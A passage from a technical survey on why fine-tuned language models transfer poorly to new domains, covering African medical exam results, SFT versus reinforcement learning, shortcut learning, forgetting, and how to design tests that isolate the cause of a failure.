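A model that answers a third of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses the rest at random, would score 50 per cent with four options and 46.7 per cent with five. This drop of 3.3 points is larger than Llama 3 8B's actual drop of 2.5 points. GPT-4o seldom had to guess, so the extra option would account for only about 0.8 of the 8.86 points it lost.

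Part of the drop in strong models' scores may come from inflated scores on MedQA, the American test. MedQA has been public for years, and its questions may have leaked into training data. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), on a family of medical models, raises this possibility for older medical tests. Olatunji and colleagues write that the African questions were new and could not have been in the GPT models' training data. Leakage would therefore create a gap between the two scores even if a model were equally good at both kinds of medicine.

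Mistakes in the answer key for the African questions would also lower the strongest models' scores most, because weak models would often have missed those questions anyway. In the blind ratings, GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers averaged 4.72 for correctness, compared with 4.63 for the human answers. These averages cover different samples of questions, but they are a reason to check the key before counting every mismatch as a model's error.

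The results also varied widely within Africa. GPT-4o answered 87 per cent of the Kenyan questions correctly, almost the same as its score on American questions. It scored 85 per cent on Malawian questions, 82 on Ghanaian, 73 on Nigerian and 70 on South African. All 54 South African questions were about paediatrics, one of the specialties in which models scored lower, and with so few questions the South African score could be off by 12 points.

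Olatunji and colleagues suspect that the mix of specialties explains much of this variation. Paediatrics, pathology, and obstetrics and gynaecology were all difficult, and together made up 58 per cent of the Nigerian questions and 23 per cent of the Ghanaian ones. But they made up 40 per cent of the Kenyan questions, on which GPT-4o did best. The difficulty of individual questions, or the way professors in each country write them, probably matters too.

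The researchers were also surprised that models did better on questions that named an African city or country than on questions that didn't. Trainees had written most of the questions with place names, and these may have been easier than the professors' questions. The place names could also have helped by indicating which diseases were likely, much as the district line probably helped the specimen model. Asking the same questions with and without the place names would separate the two explanations.

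### Medical models against their own base models

Medical models had already shown the same weakness on tests unrelated to Africa. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven medical language models with the base models they came from. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model did significantly better in 12.1 per cent of the comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2 per cent, with no significant difference in the rest.

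*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended version by the same team, covered ten medical language models. Developers had trained most of them further on medical articles, and some also on exam questions. The team chose each model's best prompt separately, from up to 110 combinations of format and examples, because a prompt designed for the medical model can put its base model at a disadvantage. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see which differences could be due to chance.

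OpenBioLLM 70B looked much better under these conditions than in the African study. With worked examples, it beat its base model on 31 per cent of the medical knowledge tests and tied on the rest. Without examples, it won on 8 per cent, tied on 69 per cent and lost on 23 per cent. OpenBioLLM 8B did worse, losing to its base model on 31 per cent of the tests with examples and 54 per cent without them.

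The testing method therefore probably explains much of the 19-point deficit on American questions in the African study. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, OpenBioLLM's developers reported 78.2 per cent on MedQA for the 70B model, while Olatunji and colleagues measured 58.6. Developers may choose flattering conditions, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of about 20 points.

Some models apparently fail because they don't state their answer in a form the marking software can read. When Olatunji and colleagues told models to act as an experienced doctor in Africa, they could not extract an answer from 153 of OpenBioLLM 70B's responses, compared with eight of Llama 3 70B Instruct's. If the same happened in the main test, it could explain at most four or five points of the difference between the two models' scores. The problem was far worse for Meditron-7B, another medical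 model, which gave no valid answer to 66 per cent of 8,380 Peruvian medical exam questions, according to *PeruMedQA* (2025). A MedGemma model with four billion weights, which the researchers had fine-tuned further with LoRA, gave a valid answer every time.

Jeong and colleagues measured the effect of format directly by restricting each model's output to the letters of the answer options. Without worked examples, this reduced the share of medical knowledge tests on which the medical models lost from 34.8 to 14.6 per cent, and raised the share they won from 9.0 to 16.9 per cent. Medical training still made no clear difference in most cases.

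The team also fine-tuned each medical model and its base model on the training questions for each test. The medical models then scored an average of 1.6 points higher than their base models on tests of medical knowledge, but had no significant advantage on questions about doctors' clinical notes. A developer who plans to fine-tune on labelled questions anyway may therefore gain little by starting from an older medical model.

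### Newer cases where medical fine-tuning helped

Fine-tuning has since produced larger gains. *Tug of Watts* (2026) reports that it raised Qwen3-14B's average score from 74.7 to 81.0 per cent on standard medical tests, none of them from African countries. The smallest model in the study, a Llama model with one billion weights, also improved on average, but it lost about two points on both the American and Indian exam sets.

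MedGemma's training did include African data. Google trained its general Gemma 3 models on a larger model's answers to medical questions, then applied reinforcement learning to some versions. The questions included 182,806 from Indian entrance exams, 9,275 in the style of the US exam and 1,003 from AfriMed-QA.

| Test | Number of questions | Gemma 3 27B (% correct) | MedGemma 27B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
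| MedQA (American) | 1,273 | 74.9 | 87.7 |
| MedXpertQA (text only) | 2,450 | 15.7 | 25.7 |
| AfriMed-QA | 25 | 72.0 | 84.0 |

The gain on MedXpertQA is the best evidence of transfer here, because Google used none of its questions in training. MedGemma 27B used extra computation to answer the MedQA and AfriMed-QA questions, which may account for some of its lead. But the smaller MedGemma 4B, which isn't reported to have used extra computation, also improved on MedQA, from 50.7 to 64.4.

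The African result is weak evidence because the test had only 25 questions. The rise from 72 to 84 per cent means 21 right answers instead of 18, and the smaller MedGemma got 13 right to the smaller Gemma's 12. Because the training data included AfriMed-QA questions, even a reliable gain would show that local data helps, not that medical training from elsewhere transfers to Africa. The scores are too imprecise to establish Asiedu's claim to Georgia Tech that MedGemma "improves performance in African contexts".

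A year later, Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gave the original 27B model 72 per cent on AfriMed-QA, the same as Gemma 3 in the earlier report. A difference of three answers was enough to erase the earlier gain. The team had revised its prompts, and the new report notes that such changes sometimes had a significant effect.

Newer general models' scores show that 25 questions are too few to compare models reliably. Gemini 3 Flash got 88 per cent right and the larger Gemini 3 Pro only 76, although they scored 94.3 and 95.1 on MedQA. In the 2025 report, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each got 21 of the 25 right. They may have missed the same four questions, perhaps because the answer key is debatable, but the report doesn't list which answers were wrong. DeepSeek R1 got 23 right, a slightly higher percentage than on the American questions.

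### Training for local conditions

A developer can also build regional disease patterns into the fine-tuning data. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, did this for a diagnostic assistant meant to run offline on ordinary laptops. They wrote 50 case templates for conditions found in East Africa and weighted them by estimated incidence, with malaria, HIV and tuberculosis among the most heavily weighted. They used a program to turn the templates into 18,000 examples and added 12,000 American and Indian exam questions on relevant subjects. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model with three billion parameters on 27,000 of these examples.

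The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in eight of ten test cases and among its top three in all ten. Those cases came from the same templates as the training data, so they can't show how the model would do with a patient whose illness doesn't match a template. The team acknowledges this and gives a range of 49 to 94 per cent for the eight-in-ten result. Ten cases are also too few to show whether weighting the diseases by local incidence was better than treating them equally.

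Exam questions may miss much of the difference between regions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions because existing tests often fail to reflect the complexity of poorly funded health systems. They argue that differences in disease, symptoms and infrastructure probably explain part of the gap between American and African scores. That is plausible, but AfriMed-QA's exam scores don't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of the number of answer options, the specialties covered or the possible leakage of American questions.

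All the AfriMed-QA questions are in English, and African languages would add a further difficulty. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 scored 92 per cent on MedQA in English, 82 in Swahili and 59 in Wolof, a language of Senegal.

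## Five explanations compared

A fine-tuned model can do well on familiar material and badly on new material for at least five reasons. It may lack facts that the new material requires. The base model may already have been weak in the new language. The same question may have a different right answer in the new domain. In these three cases, fine-tuning need not have done any harm. In the other two, fine-tuning is at fault because it taught the model a shortcut that works only on familiar material or damaged something useful in the base model. More than one reason can apply at once, and they call for different remedies.

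### Facts the model doesn't have

Some answers depend on facts that are in neither the input nor the model's weights, and training on another domain doesn't supply them. The best evidence is the specimen experiment, in which a thousand New Zealand records helped far more than twenty thousand Australian ones, presumably because a model can't learn the locations of New Zealand places such as Makarora from Australian notes.

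If a model fails because it lacks facts, adding them to the input should help, especially in the new domain. This happened with SG-KBQA, where descriptions of the relations helped far more on unseen parts of the knowledge base than on familiar questions. If adding facts makes no difference, the failure probably has another cause.

The missing-facts explanation would also be weakened if the base model could answer before fine-tuning but not afterwards. This is partly true of the specimen model. Training on Australia raised its median error in New Zealand from about 50 km to 1,706 km, so the base model must have stored the rough locations of many of the places. Missing facts therefore can't explain why the training did so much harm, though they can explain why it didn't help.

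### A base model that was weak in the language

Fine-tuning on English examples can teach a model a task, but the model still has to understand questions asked in another language. The Llama model behind the Durangaldea system was much weaker in Basque than in Spanish before any training on travel times. Translation metrics worked in Esperanto, which was in their base models' training text, but some failed in Dogri, which wasn't.

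If the base model is weak, scores should be low both before and after fine-tuning, so a good score that drops after fine-tuning needs another explanation. Yang and colleagues found that scores in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu were poor to begin with and fell further after supervised fine-tuning in English. A weak base model explains the poor initial scores but not the drop.

### Answers that change with the domain

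A model may correctly apply the rule it learned and still be wrong, because the rule is different in the new domain. This is the concept shift described earlier. For example, the same symptoms can point to malaria in one country and flu in another.

There is good evidence that different groups of annotators mark differently, but little evidence that this caused any of the measured failures. The most likely example is the biomedical translation test, where different people marked the old and new texts under slightly different instructions. Having both groups mark the same translations would test this, and if their marks agreed, the explanation would be wrong here. Sums, coordinates and database queries don't need such a test, because their correct answers are the same in every language.

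### Shortcuts that hold only in-domain

Fine-tuning favours any rule that predicts the training labels. If a crude rule and a correct one agree on almost all the training examples, fine-tuning does little to favour the correct one.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) measured how much this choice can depend on luck. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will say it does if it has learned to answer yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. That shortcut works well on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. A second test set, HANS, contains pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

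The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All the copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93 | 98 | 96 |
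| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| – extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| – passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The in-domain test would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer one copy to another. Two copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the MNLI pairs on average, yet one copy could label about two-thirds of the swapped sentences correctly and another almost none. Most copies scored far below the 50 per cent that guessing would get on HANS, and even the best scored only modestly above it. Every copy failed on passives, so luck doesn't fully explain the results.

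More training on the same examples may not fix a copy that relies on word overlap. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and others, who found that these copies and the copies using grammar lay in separate "basins". These are regions of weight settings that fit the training data well, with worse settings in between.

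A single training run can therefore give a misleading picture of how well a method transfers, and each specimen and multilingual mathematics result apparently comes from only one run. However, BERT is an old model, and newer models may vary less.

A shortcut also produces recognisable errors, because the wrong answers follow the rule learned in training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model solved 98 per cent of the familiar puzzles, but none when the prompt told it to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead.

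The researchers then kept the new prompt but marked the answers as if the old commands still applied, and the success rate was 93 per cent. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it was ignoring the instruction. The commands had never changed during training, so training had not rewarded the model for reading them.

The GLARE database model made a similar error when it answered a question about an unfamiliar operation with the closest familiar template. The Australian specimen model would show the same pattern if it placed New Zealand specimens in Australia. If its wrong points were scattered around the world, a shortcut would be a much less likely explanation.

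### Damaged features

A model's lower layers turn each input into features, a list of numbers that the output layer uses to produce an answer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that fine-tuning can damage good features even when it improves the in-domain score. They compared training the whole model with linear probing, which trains only the output layer and leaves the features unchanged.

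Their theory uses a simplified model that predicts vᵀBx, where B turns the input x into features and v is the output layer. For one training example with answer y, the squared error changes with B as follows:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial B}\,(y - v^\top Bx)^2 = -2\,(y - v^\top Bx)\,v\,x^\top$$

Each update to B is thus a multiple of vxᵀ. If a new input u is orthogonal to every training input x (xᵀu = 0), the updates don't change its features Bu. They do change the features of the training inputs, and the output layer, which also processes the unchanged features of u, adapts to those changes.

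Suppose, for example, that the right answer is always x₁ + x₂ and the base model already computes this sum as its only feature. The output layer multiplies the feature by v, which starts at 0, and x₂ is 0 in every training example.

Linear probing raises v to 1, and the model is then correct on all inputs. Full fine-tuning changes v and the weight on x₁ together and stops when their product is 1, because the training error is then zero. With very small steps, it ends with v ≈ 0.79 and the feature 1.27x₁ + x₂, so the model predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂. This fits the training data exactly but underestimates the contribution of x₂ by 21 per cent.

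A bad initial output layer causes the problem. If v starts at 1, there is no error to correct, so the features don't change. This suggests training the output layer alone first, then training the whole model starting from that layer.

Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on image classification, with six training sets and ten test sets that differed from them.

| Method | In-domain average (%) | Out-of-domain average (%) |
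|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

In one comparison, the researchers trained models on satellite images of North America. Full fine-tuning scored 56.5 per cent on more images from there, against 49.1 for linear probing, but on images from Africa and Europe it scored 32.0 against 36.6. Full fine-tuning was better out-of-domain only on two test sets whose makers had tried to reproduce the original data closely. Stopping training earlier didn't solve the problem, even when the researchers used the out-of-domain scores to choose when to stop. Full fine-tuning then averaged 61.3 per cent and linear probing 67.1.

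The evidence for the trade-off is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The theory predicts this order, but in the simplified model the unfamiliar features would hardly move at all. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) found no significant difference between the two kinds in another family of image models, and on one dataset the features of the unfamiliar images moved further. The two-stage method moved both kinds less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did, so staying close to the original features may help for some other reason.

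*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to language models. It finds that linear probing makes the output layer's weights larger, which reduces how much the features change during fine-tuning. This is most relevant when a developer attaches a new output layer, like the one that produces COMET's scores. A model fine-tuned to write text, such as the specimen model, already has a trained output layer, so although it can still lose abilities, a random output layer can't be the reason.

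### What large language models forget

Forgetting and failing to transfer are different problems. A model could forget how to write poetry and still georeference specimens from anywhere. But the same change to a model can cause both problems.

The amount of forgetting varies widely. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that standard LoRA fine-tuning left a model with 14 billion weights performing worse than one with 1.5 billion. Mixing in text similar to the original training data and penalising drift from the base model removed almost all of this decline. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that QLoRA training on a specialised programming language lowered the scores of a Qwen3 model with eight billion weights by only 2.6 points on a broad knowledge test, 1.5 on school mathematics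 and 0.6 on ordinary programming. Both studies trained small sets of added weights, so training this way doesn't prevent forgetting on its own.

Fine-tuned models often keep abilities they seem to have lost. According to *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), training on a narrow range of data changes a model's outputs quickly and its internal representations slowly. In the period between these changes, a different prompt can still bring out an ability the model no longer shows. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a related finding by Kotha and others, that fine-tuning skews a model's identification of the task rather than erasing what it can do.

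These findings suggest that some apparent damage may be a shortcut. The Australian specimen model may still retain information about roughly where Makarora is but treat every note as Australian. Asking it in ordinary words which country Makarora is in would be a simple way to check.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. The best one they found was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the base model on the new task. It measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers have moved. In one of its two directions, it is

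$$D(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base}) = \sum_y P_{\text{new}}(y)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

Much of their evidence comes from a small network that takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity (even or odd). Suppose the base network, given a 4, assigns 60 per cent to "4", 20 per cent to "8" and 20 per cent to odd digits. Removing the odd answers while keeping the ratio between the even ones gives 75 per cent to "4" and 25 per cent to "8", a divergence of 0.22 from the base network. If the training labels are always "8", the network ends at 100 per cent "8", a divergence of 1.61. Both trained networks are perfectly accurate, but the second has moved much further from the base network.

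Reinforcement learning (RL) tends to change the model less because the model learns from answers it already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL finds the fully correct solution closest to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever labels it is given. When the researchers chose labels that kept the divergence from the original model as small as possible, the supervised model forgot even less than the one trained with RL.

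In the small network, a curve based on the divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while curves based on changes in internal activity accounted for only 52 to 55 per cent. This is evidence against the idea that damaged features generally explain forgetting. It also weakens Huang and colleagues' suggestion that RL did better in mathematics because it changed the model's representations less.

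The rule is less reliable for real language models. Shenfeld and colleagues' own figure for a Qwen model with three billion weights was 71 per cent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, which would account for only about 27 per cent of the variation in a straight-line fit. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence often went with less forgetting after training on biomedical questions, although each comparison used only six models.

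### Is supervised fine-tuning the problem?

If shortcuts and forgetting both come from copying fixed answers, RL should transfer better. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights to play a card game, in which it had to combine four cards to make 24, and to follow directions through city streets. Some versions of these tasks described the cards or streets in words and others showed them in images.

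During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and the navigation commands were compass directions. The new rules made these cards worth 11, 12 and 13 and replaced the compass directions with commands like "left". The prompt stated the rules each time. The researchers also tested cards of another colour and routes in other cities.

| What changed in the test | Before (%) | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
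|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, in words | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, with images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation commands, in words | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation commands, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Every score rose with RL and fell with SFT. But the starting model had already had some SFT, which RL needed. Without it, the base model produced rambling output and RL failed in the card game. RL also failed to restore performance on new rules when it began from a model with too much SFT. The results are therefore better evidence against prolonged SFT on one fixed set of instructions than against SFT in general.

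Lin and colleagues tested this by varying the instructions. They trained new Sokoban models using random words as the names of the moves and defined the words in each prompt. They trained some of these models on written reasoning instead of answers alone.

| Training of the Qwen model | Familiar puzzles (%) | Numbers as commands (%) | Larger grid and two boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed commands | 98 | 0 | 19 |
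| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varying the commands removed the shortcut but didn't help with harder puzzles, which required reasoning as well. The comparison makes SFT look somewhat better than it is, because the reasoning came from another model already trained with RL on the same task, so the approach still depended on RL. The researchers also used the same test scores to choose the best version of each model, which a developer without new-domain labels couldn't do.

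Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that solution quality matters even when the problems are the same. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 base model with 14 billion weights on about 20,000 examples, going through each set eight times, and tested it in other subjects.

| Training data | Competition mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Graduate-level science (%) |
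|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Maths problems, long machine-written reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Same problems, only the final summary of that reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Same problems, solutions written by people | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| A number puzzle, long machine-written reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

Training on reasoning about a simple number puzzle transferred to science better than training on human solutions to real mathematics problems. The human solutions were short and often skipped steps, which may have taught the model to skip them too.

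Scores in other subjects often fell early in training and later rose above their starting point, so testing after one pass could make SFT look worse than it is. With the amount of training held constant, 2,500 examples seen eight times gave 59.9 per cent in science, compared with 46.8 per cent for 20,000 examples seen once. This is encouraging for anyone with few labels, but it conflicts with Szep and colleagues' advice to stop after two or three passes in most cases. Their advice may still be right for short answers, which are much easier to memorise than long reasoning.

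These benefits depended on the base model. A version with 1.7 billion weights improved little or got worse on every test, and seemed to copy the length of the reasoning without its substance. Training on long reasoning also made the larger models more likely to answer harmful requests. When Ren and colleagues ran RL on the same problems for the same number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, since the two methods used different amounts of compute and RL is sensitive to the design of the reward.

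Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to another imbalance in such comparisons. During RL, a model may write many answers to each problem, while SFT often uses far fewer. When they drew the SFT data from as many total attempts as RL used, SFT generalised as well as RL, and it did better with a careful mixture of sources. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that poor training conditions may explain much of SFT's bad record.

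RL can also lead when the domain hasn't changed. In *Reasoning Before Translation*, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Swiss legal translations and tested them on other texts from the same collection, and RL gave the best results. A lead for RL on new material may therefore just mean that it learned the task better, which explained most of its lead in Huang and colleagues' multilingual experiment. Huang and colleagues also used short written solutions as SFT data and a model with only three billion weights, and Ren and colleagues found both unfavourable.

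The dispute is thus now largely about the training data rather than the training method. SFT transfers badly when the instructions never vary and the answers are bare or careless, but it can transfer well when the instructions vary and the answers are full and careful. Nearly all the evidence comes from puzzles, mathematics and other tasks with answers that a program can check, so it is uncertain how much of it applies to a translation grader, which learns from human opinions and returns a single number.

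### Which explanation fits which case

Few of the studies behind the seven cases were designed to distinguish between these explanations, so much of the table below remains open. "Supported" means that a study's own results point to the explanation, and "excluded" means that the study's design or the task itself rules it out.

The biomedical translation case is the hardest to explain. The retraining experiments with COMET are evidence against gradual forgetting and weaker evidence against missing knowledge, though the first pass through the training data could have done some damage.

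The graders of mathematical reasoning tend to reject solutions that correct an earlier mistake, which suggests that they rely on a shortcut. Nobody has shown that this is why they help so little in law. The medical models have larger deficits on American questions than on the African exams, so a shortcut specific to American medicine is unlikely to explain the African results. Unreadable answers may account for some of the apparent damage.

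| Case | Missing facts | Weak base language | Answers change | Shortcut | Damage or forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-base questions | Supported for unseen parts | Excluded | Excluded | Supported | Open |
| Translation graders, biomedical text | Open, some evidence against | Unlikely | Open, plausible | Open | Open, gradual forgetting unlikely |
| Graders of reasoning steps | Weakly supported | Excluded | Open, plausible for laboratory protocols | Open, some signs | Open |
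| Mathematics across languages | Excluded | Supported for Swahili | Excluded | Open | Supported for SFT in some models |
| Basque travel queries | Excluded, the database has them | Supported | Excluded | Open | Open |
| Museum specimens, Australia to New Zealand | Supported | Excluded | Excluded | Open, likely | Open |
| African medical exams | Open | Excluded | Open | Unlikely | Open, partly answer format |

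## Designing a test that shows which shift causes the failure

Most of the seven cases have several possible explanations, either because more than one thing changed between training and testing or because nobody tested the base model. A developer can avoid both problems, often without many extra labels, by building tests that each change only one thing from the training data and running both the base and fine-tuned models on all of them.

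### Changing one thing at a time

Every example has a source, a place, a question form and a language. A random split scatters these across the training and test sets, so a museum model may be tested on specimens from sites it trained on. In a grouped split, the developer chooses one attribute and puts all examples with the same value in the same set. To test whether a model works in a new hospital, the developer puts all of each hospital's records in either the training set or the test set. GrailQA's three levels apply the same idea to query patterns and subjects.

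The Durangaldea travel system could have had five tests like these, all made of questions that the model had not seen in training:

| Test | Places | Question templates | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Familiar | Familiar | English |
| New places | New | Familiar | English |
| New question forms | Familiar | New | English |
| New language | Familiar | Familiar | Basque |
| Everything new | New | New | Basque |

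The middle three tests each differ from the control in one column, which narrows down the cause of any drop. The last test combines all three changes because changes can make each other worse. Basque adds endings to place names, so a model might do well on new villages in English and on familiar villages in Basque, but fail on new villages in Basque. If the separate changes lower the score by 5, 10 and 20 points and all three together lower it by 60, the developer has found a problem that the separate tests missed.

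Keeping templates out of training also leaves less training data. To separate the two effects, the developer can train a second model on data with the same number of examples removed at random from all templates, and give both models the same test. Any difference in their scores comes from the missing templates, apart from chance variation between training runs.

It also helps to check whether the test leaves out a whole kind of input. In a 2023 paper at GenBench, a workshop on testing generalisation, Saini, Pal and colleagues studied nine systems that extract facts, such as who founded a company, from news sentences. Earlier tests included only sentences that contained at least one such fact. When the researchers added sentences with none, F1 fell by about 10 to 15 per cent on one dataset and 6 to 14 per cent on another.

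### Four scores instead of one

Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 80 on familiar material and 65 on new material. The base model's scores show what the 15-point gap means. All the numbers here are invented:

| Base model, familiar | Base model, new | Fine-tuned, familiar | Fine-tuned, new | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 80 | 65 | The new test is harder, and the whole gain transferred |
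| 60 | 55 | 80 | 65 | Half of the gain transferred |
| 60 | 65 | 80 | 65 | None of the gain transferred |
| 60 | 75 | 80 | 65 | The model lost an ability it had before |

If B is the base model's score and F the fine-tuned model's, then

$$F_{\text{in}} - F_{\text{out}} = (B_{\text{in}} - B_{\text{out}}) + \big[(F_{\text{in}} - B_{\text{in}}) - (F_{\text{out}} - B_{\text{out}})\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty for the base model, and the second is the part of the gain that did not transfer. They are 15 and 0 in the first row of the table, and −15 and 30 in the last row.

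This is cheaper than the comparison that Calderon and colleagues recommend, because it needs no training labels from the new domain. But it is less exact, because a test that is hard for the base model may be easy for a model trained on the new domain. Only training such a model would show how much labels from that domain could add.

The base model's score is also a poor measure of difficulty if the model doesn't use the required format. The untuned Gemma model, for example, rarely used it on GLARE. Including a few worked examples in the prompt, or restricting the model to the permitted answers, reduces this problem. Developers should still read some of the base model's wrong answers to see whether it failed on the question itself or only on the format.

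Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2024), in *BERTAQA*, report a real set of four scores. Their test has 4,756 trivia questions with three options each, in both Basque and English. About half are local questions about the Basque Country and its culture, and the rest are global questions, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. They compared Llama 2 models with versions that had received further pretraining on Basque text. This is a different kind of training from fine-tuning on labels, but the comparison works in the same way. These are the scores on the English questions:

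| Llama 2 model | Local, before | Local, after | Global, before | Global, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 41.5 | 47.7 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
| 13 billion | 43.6 | 56.6 | 70.4 | 67.5 |
| 70 billion | 49.2 | 62.6 | 77.7 | 73.6 |

Basque training raised the largest model's score on local questions by 13.5 points and lowered its score on global ones by 4.1. The trained model still did 11 points better on global questions than on local ones, so testing only that version could make the training seem to have achieved little.

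A gap can shrink because some answers get worse. The smallest model's gap fell from 22.8 points to 5.5, but almost two-thirds of the drop came from worse answers to global questions.

### A grid of training and test regions

A developer with data from several regions can train one model on each region and test every model on all of them. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did this in *CultureVLM* with LLaVA-1.5, a seven-billion-weight model that takes images and text. They fine-tuned one copy for each of five continents, counting the Americas as one. In the image recognition task, the model receives a photograph of a dish, building or costume and must choose its name from four options.

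| Trained on | Africa (% correct) | Americas | Asia | Europe | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 85.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| Americas | 75.4 | 86.0 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| Asia | 75.8 | 75.8 | 88.6 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| Europe | 77.6 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 86.9 | 76.1 |
| Oceania | 64.1 | 65.3 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 84.0 |

The diagonal shows how the models scored on the continents they were trained on, from 84 to 89 per cent. On other continents they mostly scored 63 to 76. Comparisons are safest within a column, because every model in it was tested on the same questions. On African images, the model trained on Africa scored 85.8 and the others between 64.1 and 77.6. Comparisons along a row mix the effect of changing continent with differences in difficulty between continents.

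The fine-tuned models scored lower on continents they weren't trained on, but training still helped considerably there. They averaged about 72 per cent on those continents and 86 per cent on their own, while the untuned model scored 51.2 per cent overall. Training on another continent therefore provided very roughly 60 per cent of the gain from local training. The estimate is rough because Liu and colleagues don't break down the untuned model's recognition score by continent.

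The home scores are also inflated, because the training set covered everything in the test set, with different photographs. A model trained on Asia could have been trained on four pictures of Peking opera before being tested on a fifth, while a model trained on Europe had no pictures of Peking opera in its training set. Keeping some Asian dishes and buildings out of the Asian training set would show how much of the home advantage comes from familiar objects and how much from a familiar continent.

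Unequal training sets complicate the comparison further. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model trained on Oceania did worst on other regions because Oceania's data is distinctive, but a small training set is a simpler explanation, since continents with more countries supplied more data. On a second task, about cultural background, the Oceania model scored 81.2 per cent on its own region, below the models trained on the Americas (85.2), Asia (83.8) and Europe (81.7). Training on the same number of examples from each continent would show whether quantity was the reason.

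In a third task, with questions about imagined scenes, the models scored 91 to 95 per cent in their home regions and 87 to 95 per cent elsewhere. Some of the questions need little cultural knowledge. For example, one is about what an actor's face paint and elaborate costume might symbolise, and the wrong options include the weather and the importance of technology. The similar scores may therefore just mean that the questions hardly depend on the region, rather than that the models transfer almost perfectly. Giving the model the same questions without the photographs would help to check this.

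### Separating language from local knowledge

A model that fails on a Yoruba question about Nigeria may not understand Yoruba, or it may not know the fact. To tell these apart, *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) varies both the language of the question and the country it asks about. Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions about official statistics, such as the average number of children per woman. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in five languages. The table gives the average for eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

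| Language of the question | UK (% correct) | US | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.2 | 50.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.9 | 44.2 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.2 | 35.1 | 15.1 |
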